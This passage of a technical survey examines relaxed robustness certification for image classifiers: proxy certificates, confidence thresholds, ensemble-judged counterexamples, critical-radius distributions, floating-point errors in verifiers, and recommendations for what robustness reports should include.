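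The improvement in information gain is small, and Anani and colleagues chose the thresholds for assigning levels by maximizing the same measure. The drop in abstentions is clearer, and it is largest on COCO-Stuff, which has 171 labels, and grows with the noise. At a radius of 0.82, abstentions on COCO-Stuff fell from 61% to 50%.

The penalty for lost detail is also rather small. If all 19 labels were equally common, a network that gave every pixel the same fine label would score 1/19, or 0.05. Giving every pixel the same group of four labels would double the score to 0.11, although the output still wouldn't depend on the image. The penalty also depends only on the number of labels in a group, so it is the same for merging "car" with "truck" as for merging "road" with "person".

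### Proxy certificates

Smoothing typically requires running the network thousands of times for each image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce this computation by allowing a small share of certificates to be false, while keeping the labels exact.

Their proxy runs the network on one noisy copy and approves the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold λ. To set λ, they collect a few hundred unlabelled images and run the full smoothing certificate on each. They then choose the lowest λ at which the proxy approves few enough of the images that failed. With n images, the condition is

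(1 + number of failed images that the proxy approves) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where α is the tolerated rate of false approvals and r is the radius. The right-hand side is smaller than α because an attacker can raise the chance that a noisy copy gets approved. For α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5 it is 2.7%, so with 500 images the proxy may approve up to 12 that failed.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that on average, at most a share α of future images will have a prediction that the attacker changed and the proxy approved. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with α = 5%.

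| Radius | Certified by full smoothing | Approved by the proxy | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | None | – |

The proxy reduces the number of network runs per image from 2,000 to 51, and 50 of those are used only to determine the label. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image recovers the lost approvals, but this cuts the saving at radius 0.14 to a factor of 2.4.

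The 5% limit is a share of all images, not of approvals. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, false approvals made up 2.8% of all images but 6% of approved images and 12% of approved cat images. Every image that fails the full certificate is counted as unsafe, so the true error rate is probably lower. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images at that radius, only 0.7% were approved and had their label changed.

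The guarantee also assumes that the original images come from the same source as those used to set λ. It may suit a company that screens millions of images, but it offers little assurance about any particular one.

### One photograph of a dog and a cat

The methods differ in who decides that "cat" is an acceptable answer for this photograph, and when.

| Method | Who or what chooses the tolerated labels | When | Possible guarantee |
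|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | The analyst | Before any image | The label stays among the animals |
| Relaxed top-k | The network's scores, up to the analyst's limit K | For each image | The label stays "dog" or "cat" |
| Affinity | The analyst lists the sets and the scores select from them | Before any image, then for each image | The same, if an affinity set contains both |
| Smoothing top-k | The analyst names one label and sets k | During testing, when the true label is known | "Dog" stays in the top two |
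| Adaptive hierarchy | The analyst builds the tree and noisy votes select the level | Before any image, then for each pixel | "Dog" and "cat" on clear pixels, "animal" along the edges |
| Proxy | Nobody, since labels stay exact | – | Approvals are rarely wrong on average |

Here relaxed top-k robustness is more informative than the fixed group of animals, which would also allow "frog". But anyone can inspect and criticize fixed groups before the test. With relaxed top-k robustness, the tolerated labels are known only after the network has scored the image, and a badly trained network may produce sets of labels that no analyst would have approved.

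In a photograph of a dog beside a truck, a change from "dog" to "truck" is harmless, but a certificate that groups labels into animals and vehicles counts it as a failure. Relaxed top-2 robustness accepts the change if those two labels have clearly the highest scores. It would also accept the change for a photograph with no truck in it if the scores met the same condition, because the certificate depends only on the scores.

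## What do relaxed measurements show about standard robustness claims?

A standard robustness score does not show why an image failed. In the CIFAR-10 test with label groups, some of the images without a standard certificate had tolerable label changes, at least one had a change that was not tolerable, and for others verification timed out. Measuring confidence, examining the counterexamples and finding each image's own radius help distinguish these cases. Stable wrong labels and rounding errors affect both strict and relaxed certificates.

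### How confident is the network in the wrong label?

Local robustness fails whether the network is nearly certain of the wrong label or almost undecided. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, define requirements that take confidence into account. They compute it from the scores with the softmax function:

confidence in label t = 100 · exp(s_t) / (sum of exp(s_i) over all labels i).

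With thresholds τ, τ₁ and τ₂ in percent, the requirements are:

- Relaxed robustness: every changed version either keeps the original label or gets its new label with confidence below τ.
- Strong robustness: if the original label has confidence of at least τ₁, every changed version keeps that label with confidence above τ₂.
- Smoothness: the confidence in the original label always changes by less than τ.

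One CIFAR-10 network labels a photograph "horse" with 86% confidence. A change of up to 16/255 per pixel value switches the label to "deer", but with only 24% confidence, compared with 20% for "horse". This counterexample violates local robustness but not relaxed robustness at τ = 80. The same network labels another image "ship" with 96% confidence. A change within the same limit lowers that confidence to 22%, but "ship" is still the top label. This change violates strong robustness with τ₂ = 30 but not local robustness.

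Most verifiers cannot handle the exponentials directly, so Afzal and colleagues work with the winner's lead g over the runner-up. Dropping all other labels from the sum shows that the winner's confidence is at most 100/(1 + exp(−g)), which is below τ whenever g < ln(τ/(100 − τ)). For τ = 80, this bound on g is 1.39, so the verifier looks for a changed image on which a wrong label leads every other label by at least 1.39. If none exists, no wrong label can reach 80% confidence. But a lead of 1.39 does not guarantee 80% confidence. If there are ten labels and the other nine score equally, it gives only 31%, so a reported counterexample may fall below the threshold. The researchers append a few layers to the network that combine all the comparisons into one output, which lets ordinary verifiers run the search.

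The tests covered 15 networks from the 2021 to 2024 verification competitions: three small MNIST networks, eight CIFAR-10 networks with robust training, three binarized traffic-sign networks, and VGG16 on ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, raising the threshold τ produced more proofs and fewer counterexamples. VGG16 had one counterexample, in which it classified a carpenter's kit as an abacus with 38% confidence. At τ = 90, the verifier could prove that image safe.

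The traffic-sign verdicts were the same at every threshold, even 98%, with counterexamples for 42 of the 45 problems and timeouts for the other 3. One network classified an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence after a change of at most 5/255. Here the relaxed measurement makes the standard result look worse, because a system that asks for help when it is unsure would not have asked for help with this sign.

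The MNIST results are harder to interpret. Those networks had less than 57% confidence even in unaltered images, so at thresholds of 60% and above, many label changes don't count as failures. Softmax confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. With two labels, a lead of 1 gives 73% confidence, and multiplying every score by 3 raises that to 95% without changing any label. A developer could also divide all scores by a large constant and pass relaxed robustness at any radius. A threshold is informative only if confidence matches how often the network is right, and it is relevant only if the deployed system behaves differently when confidence is low.

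### When a weaker requirement gets a lower score

Afzal and colleagues also checked relaxed top-k and affinity robustness, with at most two labels per set. Their CIFAR-10 percentages correspond to these counts out of 305 problems:

| Requirement | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 220 | 44 | 41 |
| Relaxed top-2 | 157 | 28 | 120 |
| Affinity | 162 | 29 | 114 |

Standard robustness implies both of the other requirements, because each allows a set of one label. At least 220 problems therefore satisfy each requirement, yet the verifier proved only 157 and 162. It proved fewer because its search has to handle a more complicated condition and runs out of time. Carrying over the standard proofs would put the relaxed top-2 score between 220 and 277 of 305 (72% to 91%), instead of the 51% obtained from the new proofs alone. A relaxed score can badly understate robustness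 if the analyst runs each query from scratch.

### Would a person accept the new label?

Some counterexamples are not clearly errors. For example, a small change can make a handwritten 0 look like a 6, and "6" is then a reasonable label for a network to give. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues call such a case a false positive in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. In their definition, an expert assigns each changed image a set of acceptable labels, and a counterexample is a false positive if the network's label is in that set.

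Because no expert can inspect thousands of images, the study used an ensemble of other networks to judge which labels were acceptable. A label needed votes from at least 3 of 9 classifiers for MNIST and at least 4 of 13 for CIFAR-10. If no label had enough votes, the study lowered the threshold. It ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random images from each dataset and used the ensemble to judge the counterexamples.

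The headline rates, 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, each come from one network at one radius. All the published counts add up to 190 of 3,320 counterexamples (5.7%) for MNIST and 75 of 2,231 (3.4%) for CIFAR-10.

An obvious objection is that the ensemble may share the network's errors. Its members are also neural networks for the same task, and an adversarial image that fools one network can fool others. The ensemble would then excuse a real mistake. Afzal and colleagues examined this by hand for one network per dataset:

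| Images | Ensemble excused | Of these, real errors | Ensemble did not excuse | Of these, excusable | Excusable by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 48 | 13 | 647 | 44 | 79 of 695 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 4 | 603 | 27 | 35 of 615 (5.7%) |

(The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match its own counts.) The objection is partly right, since roughly three in ten of the cases the ensemble excused should not have been excused. But the ensemble more often made the opposite error, missing 44 of the 79 excusable cases on MNIST and 27 of the 35 on CIFAR-10. The hand check has its own weakness, because the researchers do not say who judged the images or whether the judges knew the network's answer.

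A further experiment suggests that fewer than 11.4% of the MNIST failures were undeserved. The researchers used the ensemble to select a set of acceptable labels for each original image, then used the verifier to search for a counterexample with a label outside that set. This is a group requirement with a separate group for every image. For one image of a 7, the acceptable labels were 1 and 7. The ordinary search had found a version that the network labelled 1, and the new search found one that it labelled 8.

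For the MNIST network in the table, the share of excusable counterexamples fell to 22 of 682, but the number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307 of 993 images. Most images with an excusable counterexample evidently had a worse one nearby, and the verifier had stopped at the first it found. Disputable counterexamples are fairly common on MNIST, but allowing for them raised this network's standard score by little more than one percentage point.

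### Why one radius is not enough

A score at a fixed radius doesn't show whether an image that passes would fail just beyond that radius or only much further out. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues instead look for each image's critical epsilon, the largest radius at which the network provably keeps the correct label.

The experiments covered 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks on 100 training images and 100 test images, excluding any that a network mislabelled. For each remaining image, a search over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 narrowed down the critical radius. The search ran two verification queries at a time, each with a one-hour limit, and dropped a query if the other made it redundant. Each search took about 12 queries on average.

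The choice of radius can change which of two networks ranks as more robust. At a radius of 0.012, the network "net" was robust on 100% of training images, compared with 93% for "relu_4_1024". At 0.04, the figures were 49% for "net" and 66% for "relu_4_1024". Someone comparing the two on a single score would therefore choose differently depending on which radius the developer had reported.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no evidence against a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the critical epsilon follows a bell curve. If the distribution is log-normal, scores at two radii determine the whole curve. The two scores for "relu_4_1024" would imply a score of roughly 85% at a radius of 0.02. Such estimates are least reliable for the least robust images, because a sample of about 100 contains few of them. Most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman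 and colleagues examined did not fit the log-normal shape. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, complete verification of the larger networks took too long to produce reliable distributions.

The same image can also be fragile for one network and robust for another. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between critical values averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and was as low as 0.13 for one pair. Networks therefore share only some of their weak spots, which modestly supports using an ensemble as a judge.

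Attack-based scores measured at a single radius have the same problem. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against perturbation size. Label groups would add a second curve, at or above the first if the groups don't overlap. The horizontal distance between the curves would show how much larger a perturbation an attacker needs to cause an error that the analyst considers serious. Bosman and colleagues measured exact labels only, but their open-source tool, VERONA, lets users substitute another robustness property.

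### Stable labels can be wrong

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. How often certified predictions are wrong depends on the task. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports the share of test images that are certified and the share that are both certified and correctly classified. On MNIST the two are almost equal, at 95.7% and 95.4%. On CIFAR-10 they are 46.1% and 36.0%, so more than one in five certified predictions is wrong. For handwritten characters with 62 labels, one in eight certified predictions is wrong.

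Verified robust accuracy leaves such certificates out. A relaxed score should likewise leave out every certificate whose group does not contain the true label.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most certificates are derived for exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only about sixteen significant digits in float64, seven in float32 and three in float16. Rounding can cause errors both when the verifier computes the certificate and when the network classifies the image.

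In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked the first kind of calculation. For a neural network, they moved an image in tiny steps until its label changed, then asked a verifier to certify the image at exactly that distance. A sound verifier must reject every such request. β-CROWN wrongly accepted 53 of 2,078 requests (2.6%) on a very small network that distinguished the digits 0 and 1. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly accepted 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) on an ordinary MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons per layer.

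These rates don't mean that 2.6% or 15.8% of published certificates are false, because the researchers chose each radius to lie right at the edge, where the smallest error matters, while a benchmark uses one radius for all images. They also measured the distances in floating point. In their tests on random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time with ordinary distance calculations, but only about 5% of the time with a guaranteed upper bound on the distance.

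Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is unreliable because rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic that rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

Murray studied rounding in the network itself, starting with a certifier that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and calculates in exact fractions. A search still found false certificates for three float32 networks, all at radii below about two millionths. A search of the certified test images at the usual radii found none.

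That reassurance depends on the weights. Float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding one million to 0.02 and then subtracting one million leaves zero. Murray used this effect to sabotage the networks, adding a huge constant in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at the usual radius. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The sabotaged CIFAR-10 network had at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of its total.

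A sound certificate has to account for rounding error. Murray's version requires the winning label's lead to exceed the largest reduction in that lead that the perturbation can cause plus the largest reduction that rounding can cause anywhere in the perturbation set. The table gives the resulting verified robust accuracy. "Measured" means that the certifier also used a float64 run of the network to tighten its rounding bound.

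| Images | Exact arithmetic | float64 | float32 | float32, measured | float16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 0% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 75.4% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 0% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 71.3% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 0% |

CIFAR-10 loses half of its exact-arithmetic certificates because the bound on rounding error is too large to confirm them, but they may still be valid. A 62-character network with the same architecture loses less than one percentage point, and Murray attributes the difference to CIFAR-10's larger inputs relative to the radius.

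α,β-CROWN assumes exact arithmetic, so the published CIFAR-10 counts carry this qualification at every level of grouping. A larger group never has a smaller margin over the labels outside it, which gives a relaxed certificate at least as much room to absorb rounding as a strict one.

### The case for the strict standard

The strict standard is still defensible because it requires no decision about which errors do harm, and those decisions are harder than they look. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues use two lists of MNIST affinity sets in the same paper. One allows a 4 to be classified as a 9, and the other allows only an 8. Their CIFAR-10 list puts "cat" in a set by itself, although confusing cats with dogs is the usual example of a tolerable error.

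The strict standard also makes scores easier to compare, because two laboratories that use the same images, perturbation set and time limit are testing the same requirement. Under a relaxed standard, they would also have to use the same label groups. A strict certificate remains useful to people who disagree about those groups, since a label that never changes stays within any group that contains it.

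Security is the strongest reason for strictness, because an attacker can look for exactly the confusions that the analyst has decided to tolerate. Suppose the analyst groups "stop" with "yield" because a robot that stops unnecessarily does little harm. The group also permits the reverse error, in which a vehicle treats a stop sign as a yield sign and drives through. Grouping labels permits errors in both directions, so to allow only one, the analyst must choose the permitted labels separately for each true label.

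The 80 km/h sign illustrates the same danger. If all speed limits were grouped together, reading it as 120 km/h would not count as an error. A confidence threshold would catch that misreading, but it could miss an attack that changes the label at low confidence. Such an attack would still succeed if the vehicle acts on the top label regardless of confidence.

Still, the strict standard involves judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as a separate label. EMNIST comes in two standard versions, one of which merges upper-case and lower-case letters that look alike. A change from "c" to "C" can therefore be a robustness failure in one version but not in the other. Two networks that fail equally often also get the same strict score, even if one network's failures are all trivial and the other's are all dangerous. The defence is a good reason to keep publishing the strict score, but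 not to publish it alone.

### What should a report state?

The most useful addition is a joint table of verdicts for the same images. In this invented example, a network labels 92 of 100 unaltered images correctly, and the verifier checks those 92 against both requirements. The groups do not overlap.

| | Relaxed: certified | Relaxed: refuted | Relaxed: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: certified | 50 | 0 | 0 |
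| Strict: refuted | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Strict: undecided | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The certified share is 50% under the strict definition and 69% under the relaxed one. The table shows that 12 of the 19 additional images change label within a group. The other 7 may be strictly robust, and the relaxed property may just have been easier to prove. Two of the undecided strict cases also turn out not to be robust, because an image that leaves its group must have changed its label. The true strict score is therefore between 50% and 60%, and the true relaxed score is between 69% and 76%.

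Readers also need to know:

- the perturbation set, the scale of the pixel values and the results at several radii
- every label group, the formula that applies it, and whether the analyst fixed the groups before seeing the results
- for confidence thresholds, how often the network is right at each level of confidence and what the system does below the threshold
- how many of the network's ordinary mistakes the groups would excuse
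- the verifier, its time limit, the number format of the deployed network, and whether the proof covers rounding
- the attack and the software library behind any upper bound

A weak implementation of an attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. Cinà and colleagues score attacks by how close they come to the best known result at every perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, the same attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another.

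Publishing the counterexamples would let others judge whether the new labels are excusable. The report should also list which labels the verifier ruled out, found or left undecided for each image, so that others can test different groups of labels.
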